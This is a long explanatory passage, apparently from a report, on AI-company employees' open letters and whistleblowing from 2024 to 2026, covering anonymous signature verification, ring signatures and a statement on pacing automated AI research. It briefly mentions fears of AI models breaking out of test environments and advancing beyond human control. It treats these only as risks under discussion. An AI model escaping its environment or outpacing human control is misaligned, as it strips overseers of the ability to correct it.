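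The signers wrote that employees should try an adequate process first and avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, so "carte blanche" is an exaggeration. But they did not say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. A deadline answers that question if a company never replies, but not if it replies just before the deadline that it has looked into the concern and sees no problem.

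Thezvi supports the first three principles but thinks the fourth goes too far. He also doubts that any company's promise not to retaliate would be credible. He would rather have employees break the rules in an extreme case and accept the consequences. This avoids encouraging leaks, but it depends on employees being as willing as Kokotajlo to risk most of what they own.

The signers also argued that ordinary whistleblower law would not protect them, because it focuses on illegal activity. Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer, partly disagreed. He told Whistleblower Network News that about 45 states, including California, have public-policy exceptions that should cover an employee with a valid concern about a catastrophe, even if nobody broke the law. However, he was talking about warnings to the authorities, while the letter's fourth principle concerns warnings to the public.

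### Did confidentiality explain the lack of detail?

Casey Newton sympathized with the signers but was disappointed by how little they said. In Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), he found only one specific complaint, and it came from Kokotajlo's interview with The New York Times rather than the letter. According to Kokotajlo, some staff thought that Microsoft had added an updated GPT-4 to its Bing search engine before anyone had tested it properly. At the time, Microsoft denied this. Newton also complained that people who sign such letters rarely connect their fears to particular products and decisions, or describe what safe development would look like.

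Newton himself suggested in the signers' defence that their contracts stopped them from saying more. This is partly right. OpenAI's releases in May let former employees criticise the company, but they still had to keep its secrets. Kokotajlo had never signed the exit agreement, but he had accepted confidentiality obligations when he joined. Lessig said his clients were still worried about legal liability. Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI employee, said confidentiality agreements were one of the main obstacles to criticism, since they cover anything a person has seen internally.

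Confidentiality doesn't explain everything that was missing, though. When Newton and his co-host pressed Kokotajlo for examples on their podcast, he said his obligations made this "tricky". He also said that nobody needed OpenAI's secrets to understand the danger, because the evidence was public. If so, the signers could have set out that evidence. They could also have described safe development without revealing anything confidential.

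Better support for the defence came in July, when The Washington Post quoted several OpenAI employees on the testing of GPT-4o, a model released in May. They said the company had "squeezed" its safety tests to meet the launch date, according to a letter to Altman from Grassley (2024), a Republican senator who has long worked on whistleblower protection. So some insiders did have specific complaints, whether or not any of them had signed the June letter. But in June, readers could not tell whether an employee was unable to speak or had nothing to report. The June letter was good evidence that some insiders feared retaliation, but it gave readers little reason to think any particular system was dangerous.

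### A complaint with the contracts attached

Meanwhile, one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained about OpenAI's contracts to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the law protecting people who report securities violations. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* dates the complaints to June. In *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, Kohn (2024) says his firm represented "one or more employees or former employees" and followed up with a letter to the SEC's chairman on 1 July. The letter became public on 13 July, after the Post obtained a copy from Grassley's office.

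Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) lists four violations that the whistleblowers alleged. The ban on criticism had no exception for reports to the SEC. Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They had to keep the agreements containing these violations secret, and they had to give up the rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers. The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect OpenAI's contracts, make the company tell all past and current employees about the violations and their right to report, and fine it for every improper agreement.

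This complaint largely avoided the trade-off between providing evidence and staying anonymous. The whistleblowers gave the SEC documents, so its lawyers could read the clauses without having to know or trust the senders. OpenAI used standard paperwork, so a copy did little to identify who had sent it. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed such agreements. Someone reporting a dangerous model would rarely have the same advantage, because far fewer people would have seen the test results.

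The complaint's effect is much harder to determine. Kohn said the SEC had responded to it. An SEC representative told Business Insider that the agency does not comment on whether a submission exists (*Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC*, 2024), and no outcome has become public. That secrecy helps protect whistleblowers, but it also prevents colleagues who are considering the same channel from learning whether it works.

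### What changed because of the letter

OpenAI had already made its main concessions when the letter appeared on 4 June. It promised on 18 May not to cancel vested equity, and within a week it had dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers. Anthropic, which had used similar terms in severance agreements, began removing them on 1 June. These changes met much of the letter's first demand, and Kokotajlo's refusal and Piper's reporting deserve most of the credit for them.

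OpenAI's spokesperson responded to the letter by saying the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". It also pointed to its anonymous hotline and a safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, but it had set up both before the letter. It did not commit to the process the signers wanted, in which regulators and an independent organisation would receive reports alongside the board.

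The letter probably had more influence on politicians. Warren and Trahan (2024), two Democratic members of Congress, cited it when they wrote to Altman in July. They quoted the whole group as having "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". Those words don't appear in the letter but closely match Kokotajlo's account of his own resignation. Nanda, who had signed without any complaint about his employers, had good reason to object. People who sign a joint statement risk having its best-known signer's views attributed to them.

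Grassley cited both the letter and the SEC complaint on 1 August, when he asked OpenAI for its revised contracts. OpenAI replied that it had voided the non-disparagement terms in May and that its policy protects reports to any government agency (Press Herald, *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff*, 2024). AIWI says the case influenced the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act and California's SB 53, though it has some interest in that conclusion because Kokotajlo and Russell both belong to one of its campaigns. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, had also included whistleblower protections. The letter may have helped such proposals, but politicians were also responding to the press reports and the SEC complaint, so nobody can cleanly separate the effects.

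Signing does not seem to have badly damaged the named signers' careers. According to AIWI, Saunders and Ziegler now work at Anthropic, Hilton runs the Alignment Research Center, and Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind. Wainwright has a technical job at an organisation he has not named, and Kumar leads an open-source software project. But six of the seven had already left the company they had worked at or were known for criticising, and several went to organisations that value safety research. Their careers are therefore weak evidence of what would have happened to the four people still at OpenAI if they had signed their names.

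## We Will Not Be Divided: verified anonymous signatures, February 2026

The Right to Warn letter had six anonymous signers and did not explain how anyone had checked them. *We Will Not Be Divided*, an open letter that employees of Google and OpenAI signed twenty months later, had far more anonymous signers, and its organisers explained their checks.

The letter came out of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic refused to let the military use its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reports that defence officials insisted on using AI models for "all lawful purposes". They gave Anthropic until Friday 27 February 2026 to agree, and threatened to label it a "supply chain risk" if it refused. The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI. The signers asked the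 leaders of both companies to stand together and refuse the uses Anthropic had refused.

The signers wrote that the Pentagon was trying to split the companies by making each afraid that its rival would yield. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they added, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. The signers were mainly stating their own views, so the number of signatures was most of the evidence. A false signature therefore does more harm to a letter like this than to a leak that comes with documents.

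### From 200 signatures to almost a thousand

Axios made the first dated count on the Thursday evening. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* gave a second soon after, and *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) a third on the Saturday. The March figure comes from Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026).

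| Date in 2026 | Google | OpenAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February, 5:30 p.m. Pacific time | over 160 | over 40 | over 200 |
| About 27 February | almost 400 | the rest | over 450 |
| 28 February | 573 | 93 | 666 |
| 10 March | not given | not given | nearly 900 |

When about 450 people had signed, roughly half had chosen to stay anonymous. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put the total at almost a thousand.

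The signers were a small minority at both companies and could not speak for either workforce. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had nearly 200,000 employees, so the 573 signers from Google were about 0.3% of them. OpenAI had fewer than 10,000, so its 93 signers were at least 0.9%. One advantage of the low share was that managers could infer almost nothing about employees who did not sign. In November 2023, by contrast, 97% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter demanding Altman's return, which exposed the few who refused.

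### What the companies did

On the Friday, Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company shared Anthropic's red lines. That afternoon he told a staff meeting that a deal with the Pentagon was taking shape, and a few hours later he announced it. He said the government was willing to write OpenAI's limits into the contract, including bans on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. About 70 OpenAI employees had signed the letter by then, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* (2026).

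The deal drew a public backlash. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by 3 March, OpenAI was renegotiating the agreement, which it called "rushed", to add explicit bans on domestic surveillance of Americans. The letter may have contributed to the renegotiation, but nobody can isolate its effect because so many other people were complaining.

Google took two months longer to sign. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), the safety researcher Alex Turner describes trying to stop the deal. In April, more than 600 employees, including Turner, signed another letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified AI work. Google signed a classified deal anyway. Under its terms, the military "should not" use the AI in certain ways. Turner points out that this wording is not binding, and he judged the terms weaker than OpenAI's.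 He resigned, and *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a research engineer, Sofia Liguori, also left in protest in October.

There is better evidence that a much shorter list of names had an effect. In March, more than 30 Google and OpenAI employees, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, publicly signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. Turner quotes a New York Times report that the brief added to some Pentagon officials' worries about relying on Google, which had dropped a military contract in 2018 after staff protests. Turner had expected something like this, because he thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit but would care about losing a few people it could hardly replace. Anonymous signers cannot apply that pressure, because the company doesn't know whom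 it might lose.

### How the organisers checked a signature

The organisers described a simple procedure for people who wanted to sign anonymously:

1. The signer filled in a form and supplied a work email address or other proof of employment.
2. One organiser reviewed the evidence.
3. The organisers deleted the signer's personal data within 24 hours.
4. The public list gained an entry without a name.

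The organisers did not work for Google or OpenAI and said they had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group. Neither company could therefore order them, as employees, to hand over the list. But an outsider is less likely than a colleague to notice that a job title or badge looks wrong.

Readers could check some of this work by contacting people who had signed by name. If a reporter picked 20 of them at random and all 20 confirmed that they had signed, it would be unlikely that more than about 14% of the named signatures were false. This would be some evidence that the organisers were careful, but little evidence that the anonymous half of the signatures were genuine, because a forger would choose to sign anonymously.

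The organisers admitted that someone had used a software bug to create a false signature and that two other signatures were duplicates. Three bad entries among hundreds would barely change the total, and organisers who wanted to inflate it would have had little reason to mention them. But the bug is more worrying than the duplicates, because reviewing each applicant carefully doesn't help if someone can bypass the review.

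### Why deletion makes duplicates hard to catch

Suppose an employee signs anonymously, and the organiser checks her work address, adds an anonymous entry and then deletes her details. If she later signs again, perhaps because she wasn't sure the first attempt had worked, her address will pass the check and the organiser will have no record to compare it with, so she will be counted twice. There may therefore be more duplicates than the two already known.

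The organiser could instead keep a "hash" of each address, a fingerprint that software computes from the text. If Maya tried to sign twice, both attempts would produce the same fingerprint. But her employer has a list of every work address, so if it obtained the fingerprints, it could quickly compute one for each employee and see who had signed. Mixing a secret key into the calculation would prevent this, unless the employer also got the key. With ordinary records like these, any information that lets the organiser recognise Maya when she comes back also lets someone test whether she signed.

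Deletion has other drawbacks. Maya can't easily withdraw her signature, since nobody knows which entry is hers, and an outside auditor can't repeat the checks. If her employer guesses that she signed and dismisses her, the organisers have no record to help her prove that she signed. They still probably made the right choice, because a few duplicates matter much less than a leaked list of several hundred people who had asked to stay anonymous.

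### Whom an anonymous signer has to trust

Maya has to trust the organiser to delete her details, and to keep them from hackers and courts until then. She also has to trust the company that provides the form, which may keep backups or access logs after the organiser deletes the entry. If the provider were Google, a Google employee would be sending the information to their own employer.

The employer's own logs are the hardest problem. Trapp's *Selfhood in the Shadows* describes tools that a Harvard laboratory built in 2025 with Psst, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers. The developers avoided the usual method of sending a confirmation link to a work address because, Trapp explains, the employer can access that account and could work out why the message was there.

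If 400 employees of one company confirm their signatures this way and 200 let the organisers publish their names, the company can search its mail system for everyone who received the confirmation message, remove the 200 public names, and identify the 200 anonymous signers. The organisers' promise to delete data does not cover the company's mail records. Another form of proof, such as a photograph of a badge, leaves no trace in the company's mail, but the food-delivery hoaxer had shown a month earlier how easy such a photograph is to fake.

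Employees can also reveal their views before they sign anything. Turner posted a message supporting Anthropic in an internal Google DeepMind channel, and more than 125 colleagues responded with a heart. He noted who they were and privately asked them to sign a petition to Dean, which gathered about 250 signatures in a day or two. Anyone else in the channel could have identified the same people.

### The Amazon letter of November 2025

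Three months before the Google and OpenAI letter, more than 1,000 Amazon employees signed an open letter without publishing their names. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice addressed it to the chief executive, Andy Jassy, and warned that Amazon's rush into AI would damage democracy, jobs and the climate. The group demanded clean power for data centres, a say for ordinary employees, and no AI for violence, surveillance or mass deportation. The list eventually reached 1,235 employees. *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter* (Paoli, 2025) gives Amazon's workforce as 1.53 million, so about 0.08% of employees signed.

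The organisers promised to publish nothing about individual signers until at least 1,000 had joined, so early signers never appeared on a short public list. The organisers also kept signers' contact details to verify employment and send updates. This let them catch someone who signed twice several months apart, which the organisers of the 2026 letter could not do. But a leak or court order could have exposed the signers for as long as the file existed.

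The Amazon list gives job titles, and often the part of the company, instead of names. Dozens of entries give only "SDE II", a grade of software engineer, which reveals almost nothing about who signed. Others combine a less common job with a particular warehouse or executive's division, which could narrow the possible signers to one or two people. The organisers also defined "Amazon employee" broadly, since some signers' titles show that they drive for separate delivery firms.

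Job titles would be more useful on a warning about a dangerous model. A signer listed as "Member of the evaluation team" may have seen the tests, whereas a "Google employee" could work in advertising sales. The more specific title would also help the company narrow its search for the signer. Amazon could respond without disputing who had signed. Its spokesperson called the claim that it had abandoned its climate commitments "categorically false" and listed its energy projects.

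### Ring signatures

Cryptography can remove the organiser from the process. In *How to Leak a Secret* (2001), Rivest, Shamir and Tauman imagine a cabinet member who wants to tell a journalist about the prime minister's misconduct. The journalist needs to know that the story came from the cabinet, but must not learn which member sent it. Their solution, a ring signature, lets anyone check that some member of a group signed a message without finding out who.

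The method relies on pairs of keys. Anyone can use a person's public key to turn one number into another, but only the owner of the matching private key can choose an output and find the input that produces it.

Suppose Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev make up a testing team, and Ben wants to report that a model failed a safety test. In a version with very small numbers, he does this:

1. He uses a public formula to turn his message into a target number, say 50.
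2. He picks random inputs for the other three and runs them through their public machines. Out come 17 for Ana, 62 for Chloe and 88 for Dev.
3. These add up to 167. Only the last two digits count, so he has 67 and needs another 83 to reach 150, which ends in 50.
4. He uses his private key to find an input that makes his own machine produce 83.
5. He publishes the message, the four public keys and the four inputs.

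The journalist runs the inputs forwards and gets 17, 83, 62 and 88. They add up to 250, which ends in 50, so the signature is valid. Somebody must have run a machine backwards to make the total fit, but the journalist can't tell from the numbers whose machine it was. If anyone changes the message, the target changes and the signature fails. The real system uses enormous numbers and combines them through layers of encryption because a cheat can defeat simple addition, as Rivest and colleagues show.

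Nobody can pick out Ben from the signature alone with better than a one in four chance, even with unlimited computing power. A judge can't force the journalist to reveal Ben's name, because the journalist never had it. Ben still has to send the message through a service that hides where it came from, and his manager may be able to rule out some of the other three possible signers.

Ben didn't need his colleagues' permission to include them. This makes the method practical for a lone whistleblower, but it puts three people under suspicion for something they may know nothing about. He could protect everyone better by using the keys of 400 employees. The journalist would then learn only that one of those 400 wrote the message, which is much weaker evidence that the writer saw the test.

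Ring signatures of this kind can't reliably count supporters, because Rivest and colleagues designed them so that nobody can link two signatures to the same person. Ben could sign an open letter four times and appear to be the whole team. Cryptographers later developed "linkable" versions, in which each private key produces the same anonymous tag every time it is used, so a repeated tag would reveal Maya's second signature. Only Maya can produce her tag, so her employer can't use a full staff list to work out which tag is hers.

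The main practical obstacle is that every member of the ring needs a public key that readers can connect to them, and most companies don't publish a list of employees' keys. A company could set up a similar system called a group signature, but its group manager can identify the signer, so it would be a poor choice for someone warning about management.

### Proving a work email address without showing it

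Far more employees have a work email address than a published key. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so an employee can prove that they control an address at the company without revealing which one.

Aztec's *StealthNote* explains how one app does this. When someone signs in with a work account run by Google, Google issues a digitally signed token containing their name and email address. The app adds a fingerprint of the message to the token. It then produces a proof that Google signed the token, that the address belongs to the company and that the fingerprint matches the message. Readers can check the proof without seeing the token. Guo and Chung (2023) built an earlier system, *Nozee*, on the same idea.

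If Ben's company has 3,000 addresses, such a proof shows that someone with one of them posted his message, but not that he belongs to the testing team. It also hides him from readers better than from his employer, which may be able to see that he signed in to the app. This is a particular problem for Google employees, because Google issues the token.

Trapp describes ways to avoid such traces. In one, the tool generates a random shopping list, and the employee sends it from a work account to a personal one. The company's mail server adds a digital signature to outgoing email, so the employee can upload the message as proof of a work address. The list has to be random and new, or someone could upload an old email that a colleague sent them. The employer sees only a shopping list, although a company that knew about the tool could search for odd ones. Another prototype proves that a site such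 as LinkedIn has already verified a person's work address. This also works for former employees if they verified the address before leaving.

### What the proofs leave open

A valid ring signature shows that someone used one of the listed private keys, and a valid email proof shows that someone controlled an address, but neither shows that the message is true. Ben's signature would still be valid if he had misread the test results. A thief with his key or password could also produce a valid signature or proof.

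Email proofs are also weak against the company itself, which controls its mail system and can create as many addresses as it likes. A dishonest company could use these addresses to post false warnings that appear to come from insiders, then expose the errors to discredit real warnings.

No AI company insider is publicly known to have used either method to support a warning, though someone could have shown a proof privately to a journalist. Early users of StealthNote came from cryptocurrency organisations and universities including Columbia and Cornell, and mostly posted short greetings, according to BitDegree. An insider who can't read the code has to trust the people who wrote it, much as the 2026 signers trusted an organiser. Using an obscure tool may also make the insider easier to identify, since an employer could start with the few employees known to be interested in cryptography.

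## Pacing the Frontier: a joint statement that executives also signed, July 2026

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division signed the joint statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), alongside more than a thousand employees. Google and OpenAI employees had used an earlier joint statement, in February, to press their own leaders.

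The signers were mainly worried about AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, more than about the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier. Through this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, each generation could build the next faster than people could follow. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic said in June that its model Claude was already writing more than 80% of the company's code.

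### What the signers asked for

The signers asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said "they don't want a pause", only the option of one.

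The signatories went to a government because of competition. If only one developer slows down, its rivals overtake it and the danger remains, but if every developer does, they all gain time for safety work. A company that would welcome a general slowdown may therefore refuse to go first, much like a researcher who would sign a warning only after three colleagues had. Each company or country would also need a way to check that the others were keeping to the slowdown. Some of the experts Nolan cites have nuclear arms control in mind.

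### Who signed

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the public list on the first day, when it had 1,134 entries. Counting them by employer gives these figures:

| Employer | Named | Anonymous | Total | Anonymous share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 405 | 128 | 533 | 24% |
| OpenAI | 272 | 58 | 330 | 18% |
| Google | 124 | 67 | 191 | 35% |
| Meta | 51 | 11 | 62 | 18% |
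| Others | 15 | 3 | 18 | 17% |
| All | 867 | 267 | 1,134 | 24% |

Some signers counted as "named" are not listed under their full names. A well-known OpenAI employee signed with his real name but appears under his pseudonym, "Roon", which he said the organisers preferred. A few others gave only a first name or a surname. Readers can still contact most of the named signers, so the total depends much less on the organisers' checks than it did in February.

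More people signed over the next few days. The total passed 1,200 on 29 July, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gives 1,324 by 2 August. Ilya Sutskever, who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, was among them.

Andrew Trask roughly estimated the share of staff who had signed the statement by the first evening. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces his figures: 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google. Trask searched the statement's web page for each company's name and divided the number of matches by the company's number of employees on LinkedIn. Both numbers are unreliable. The search can count someone twice if their job title includes the company's name, and LinkedIn's count includes some people who have left but not updated their profiles and misses employees who never made one.

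The Google figure is the least reliable. Trask divided the number of Google signers by 10,219, which is roughly the size of Google DeepMind, but anyone at Google could sign, and one signer works on security for Google Cloud's media customers. If the right denominator is the headcount of Google's parent company, the share is about 0.1%. Most Google entries don't give a division, so nobody can work out the share for DeepMind alone. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is more reliable, because LinkedIn's figures would have to be wrong by a factor of about three to close it.

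### Does management's support make the warning stronger?

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies soon after it appeared. Notebookcheck names two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, as the organisers, but Altman, who was not on the first-day list, told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI who signed were endorsing a position their employers had already stated, so neither company had to change its own. Anthropic had called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* quotes a June memo in which Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they wanted the world to be able to slow frontier development "when needed".

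The executives' signatures make the warning harder to dismiss, because a company can describe a lone dissenter as bitter or badly informed but can hardly say that about its own chief scientist. Executives also see more than most employees do. The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and an executive's signature is nearly direct evidence of what their company believes. Some employees added their own observations. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the team that trains Anthropic's base models, commented that the models were doing more of the work every month.

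The more alarming claim, that progress could outrun human control, is a forecast, so executives have no direct evidence for it, though agreement among fierce competitors carries some weight. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, told Nolan that the consensus was striking because of the industry's "many bitter rivalries".

Critics suspected other motives. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* describes the charge that big developers want rules to keep out smaller rivals. A warning that a product may soon be too powerful to control is also a kind of advertisement for it. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected to the signers asking for help at all, saying, "It is their company. They could just stop."

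Competition is a fair answer to Sinofsky, since one company might achieve little by stopping alone. But a company with competitors can still say what evidence would convince it that it was time to slow down. The statement describes no such evidence and contains no test results.

Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer, answered the charge of bad faith in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026). He writes that he signed because he agreed with the statement, and that he believes everyone he knows who signed was sincere. He is probably right about them, but a company can have selfish reasons to endorse a statement that its engineers signed sincerely.

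Management's support can also make an ordinary signature weaker evidence that the signer is worried. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of worried employees and 1% of unworried ones would sign if their bosses kept quiet. A worried employee would then be 20 times as likely to sign as an unworried one. Once the chief executive signs, the rates might rise to 30% and 10%, because signing is now safe and perhaps good for a career. The list would be longer, but a worried employee would be only three times as likely to sign as an unworried one.

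Nobody knows the real signing rates, but the pressure to sign can't have been very strong across the whole staff. If Trask's estimate is roughly right, about 90% of Anthropic's employees had not signed by the first evening, even though their chief executive had, so not signing would not have made anyone stand out. Senior people may have felt more pressure, since thezvi observes that far more than 4% of the best-known names were on the list.

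Meta is the exception. Its chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed on the same day that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival developers' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that the company declined to comment on the statement. The 62 signers from Meta were at odds with their chief executive's public line, so their signatures are better evidence of independent conviction than the 533 from Anthropic, though there are far fewer of them.

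The same statement could therefore be company policy at Anthropic and close to dissent at Meta. Even at Meta, the signers did not accuse their employer of anything. Anthropic's willingness to endorse a warning about the whole industry is poor evidence of how it would treat an employee who wrote that its latest model should not have been released.

### Why 267 people still withheld their names

It seems odd for employees to sign anonymously when their employer agrees with them. No one has surveyed the anonymous signers, so any explanation is partly a guess.

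Timing could explain some of it, since OpenAI and Anthropic announced their support only after the statement was public, and people who signed before then may not have known it was coming. An endorsement also doesn't bind a future employer or a hostile line manager. The endorsements did little to protect employees who later fell out with their companies over other matters, and two named signers, Jacob Coxon of Anthropic and Jasmine Wang of OpenAI, left within a few months.

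Some signers may have been more worried about people outside their company. They were petitioning an administration that disliked AI regulation, and an employee on a visa might not want to appear on such a list. Christian Ryan of Anthropic mentioned being a foreign national and signed by name anyway. Others may not have wanted strangers to find their opinions with a search engine.

The company figures only loosely fit the idea that people are more likely to sign anonymously when management is silent. Google did not immediately respond to questions about the statement and had the highest anonymous share, at 35%. Meta did not endorse the statement either, yet its share was as low as OpenAI's. But Meta had so few signers that five more anonymous ones would have brought its share level with Anthropic's. The most frightened people at Meta may also not have signed at all, which would leave them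 out of the percentages.

The July share was about half the share among the early signers in February. Management's support probably made it easier for people to sign by name, but the two statements differed in too many other ways to be sure.

Only five of the 267 anonymous signers left a public comment, compared with 65 of the 867 named signers. The most informative of the five came from someone at Anthropic, who wrote that people inside the companies were debating whether AI would advance itself beyond human control "in two years or four". Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a colleague who signed by name, was harsher, calling it "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do" to build machines smarter than humans without knowing how to control them.

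### Strong wording or many names

Nate Soares went through the statement clause by clause and thought it was too weak. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants the world to stop developing more capable AI.

The signers began by saying that AI could bring a much better future but that this was "not guaranteed". Soares compared them to engineers discussing a bridge that some experts gave a 2–20% chance of collapsing and others gave over 90%. He argued that the authorities would close such a bridge at once, and that nobody would open a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring.

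He also objected to the phrase "address emerging risks", because a member of the public might think of models that break out of test environments when a signer might mean machines that replace humanity. He saw little use in "security measures" against an AI that is rapidly improving itself. He would have written that society "may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

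The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) preferred Soares's sentence to the original but supported both. He thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatures. In his view, the statement said about as much as it could without losing important signatories. It asked for preparation, which people could support without agreeing that the danger had arrived. It used "pace" where earlier campaigners had used "pause", and its vagueness about the worst outcomes was deliberate.

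The public comments suggest thezvi was right about the signatures. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought an attempt to slow AI could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead. It seems unlikely that all three would have signed Soares's version.

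The mild wording attracted signatories who had disagreed about the Right to Warn letter. Joshua Achiam, who had criticised that letter, signed the statement. So did William Saunders, Daniel Ziegler and Neel Nanda, who had all signed the letter.

But the comments also support Soares's complaint about ambiguity. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want an "indefinite ban on AI development". He and Moore signed the same sentence, and an outsider who sees only the total can't tell how many signers agree with either of them. Thezvi infers a lot from the statement when he writes that many employees are "terrified". Some commenters do say they are scared, but Nate Kratzer of Meta thinks good outcomes are the most likely.

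The organisers could have avoided some of this by letting signers tick a second, stronger sentence. Readers would then have seen how many people supported each version. But executives would have had to tick the box or visibly leave it empty, and some might have preferred not to sign at all.

### How Washington responded

The government had no duty to answer, and it was also getting other advice from the same industry. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that four days earlier, Nvidia's chief executive had rallied companies behind a letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI later signed that letter too.

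A reader of thezvi's post doubted that the pacing statement would work, because employees can pressure their managers, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, but have no similar leverage over a government. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that public signals from credible people make it less risky for politicians to act.

Altman certainly had access to senior officials. mtslive's *7/28* lists his planned meetings that week with the commerce secretary, the treasury secretary and Senator Mark Warner, and Altman said he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials. An unsigned letter can't get its author such meetings. Altman would probably have had them without the statement, though, so it's unclear how much the other signers added.

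The administration's later actions are hard to connect to the request. In August it finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but officials had been working on the framework before the statement came out. The administration had still not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

In September, Trump rejected the industry leaders' calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". On 29 September, the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. This approach falls short of leading an international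 effort to control the pace of development.

### The antitrust suit

Executives' signatures, unlike those of ordinary employees, created a risk that their companies would be accused of colluding. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They claimed that the companies had illegally agreed to slow their progress, which would make the subscriptions less valuable, and asked to represent subscribers nationwide.

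The plaintiffs cite the July statement as evidence that this coordination began to take shape months earlier. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they point to the passage about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signers had included it to explain why they needed the government, but the plaintiffs use it to suggest that rivals were looking for a way to stop competing.

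On its own, the July statement looks like weak evidence of an illegal deal. The signers asked a government to act, and US courts generally allow competitors to lobby the government together. The plaintiffs object to the companies agreeing among themselves to slow down, not to a company slowing down by itself. They say they also don't object to companies asking for regulation or for an antitrust exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

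Some signers had come closer to that. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote in his comment that he would like developers to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government got involved. Others anticipated the legal problem, including Stephanie Chan of Google, who listed antitrust rules among the obstacles to coordination.

The company leaders disagreed about how serious the obstacle was. Amodei wanted the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for one.

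A thousand researchers don't decide how fast their companies go, so they can't agree to slow them down. Amodei and Pachocki have far more say, which makes their signatures more persuasive to a government but also more useful to a plaintiff. The suit could make company lawyers wary of letting executives sign the next joint warning. If the case gets far enough, the plaintiffs may also ask for drafts and correspondence about the July statement, including any records the organisers still have that identify the anonymous signers.

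## Reporting lines inside AI companies

Insiders can use a joint statement to show the public that many of them are worried, but it is poorly suited to reporting a specific problem, such as a team skipping a safety test. AI developers want employees to report such problems internally. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all say they have a whistleblowing policy, but the policies differ in what they cover and how much of them is public.

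### The case for telling the company first

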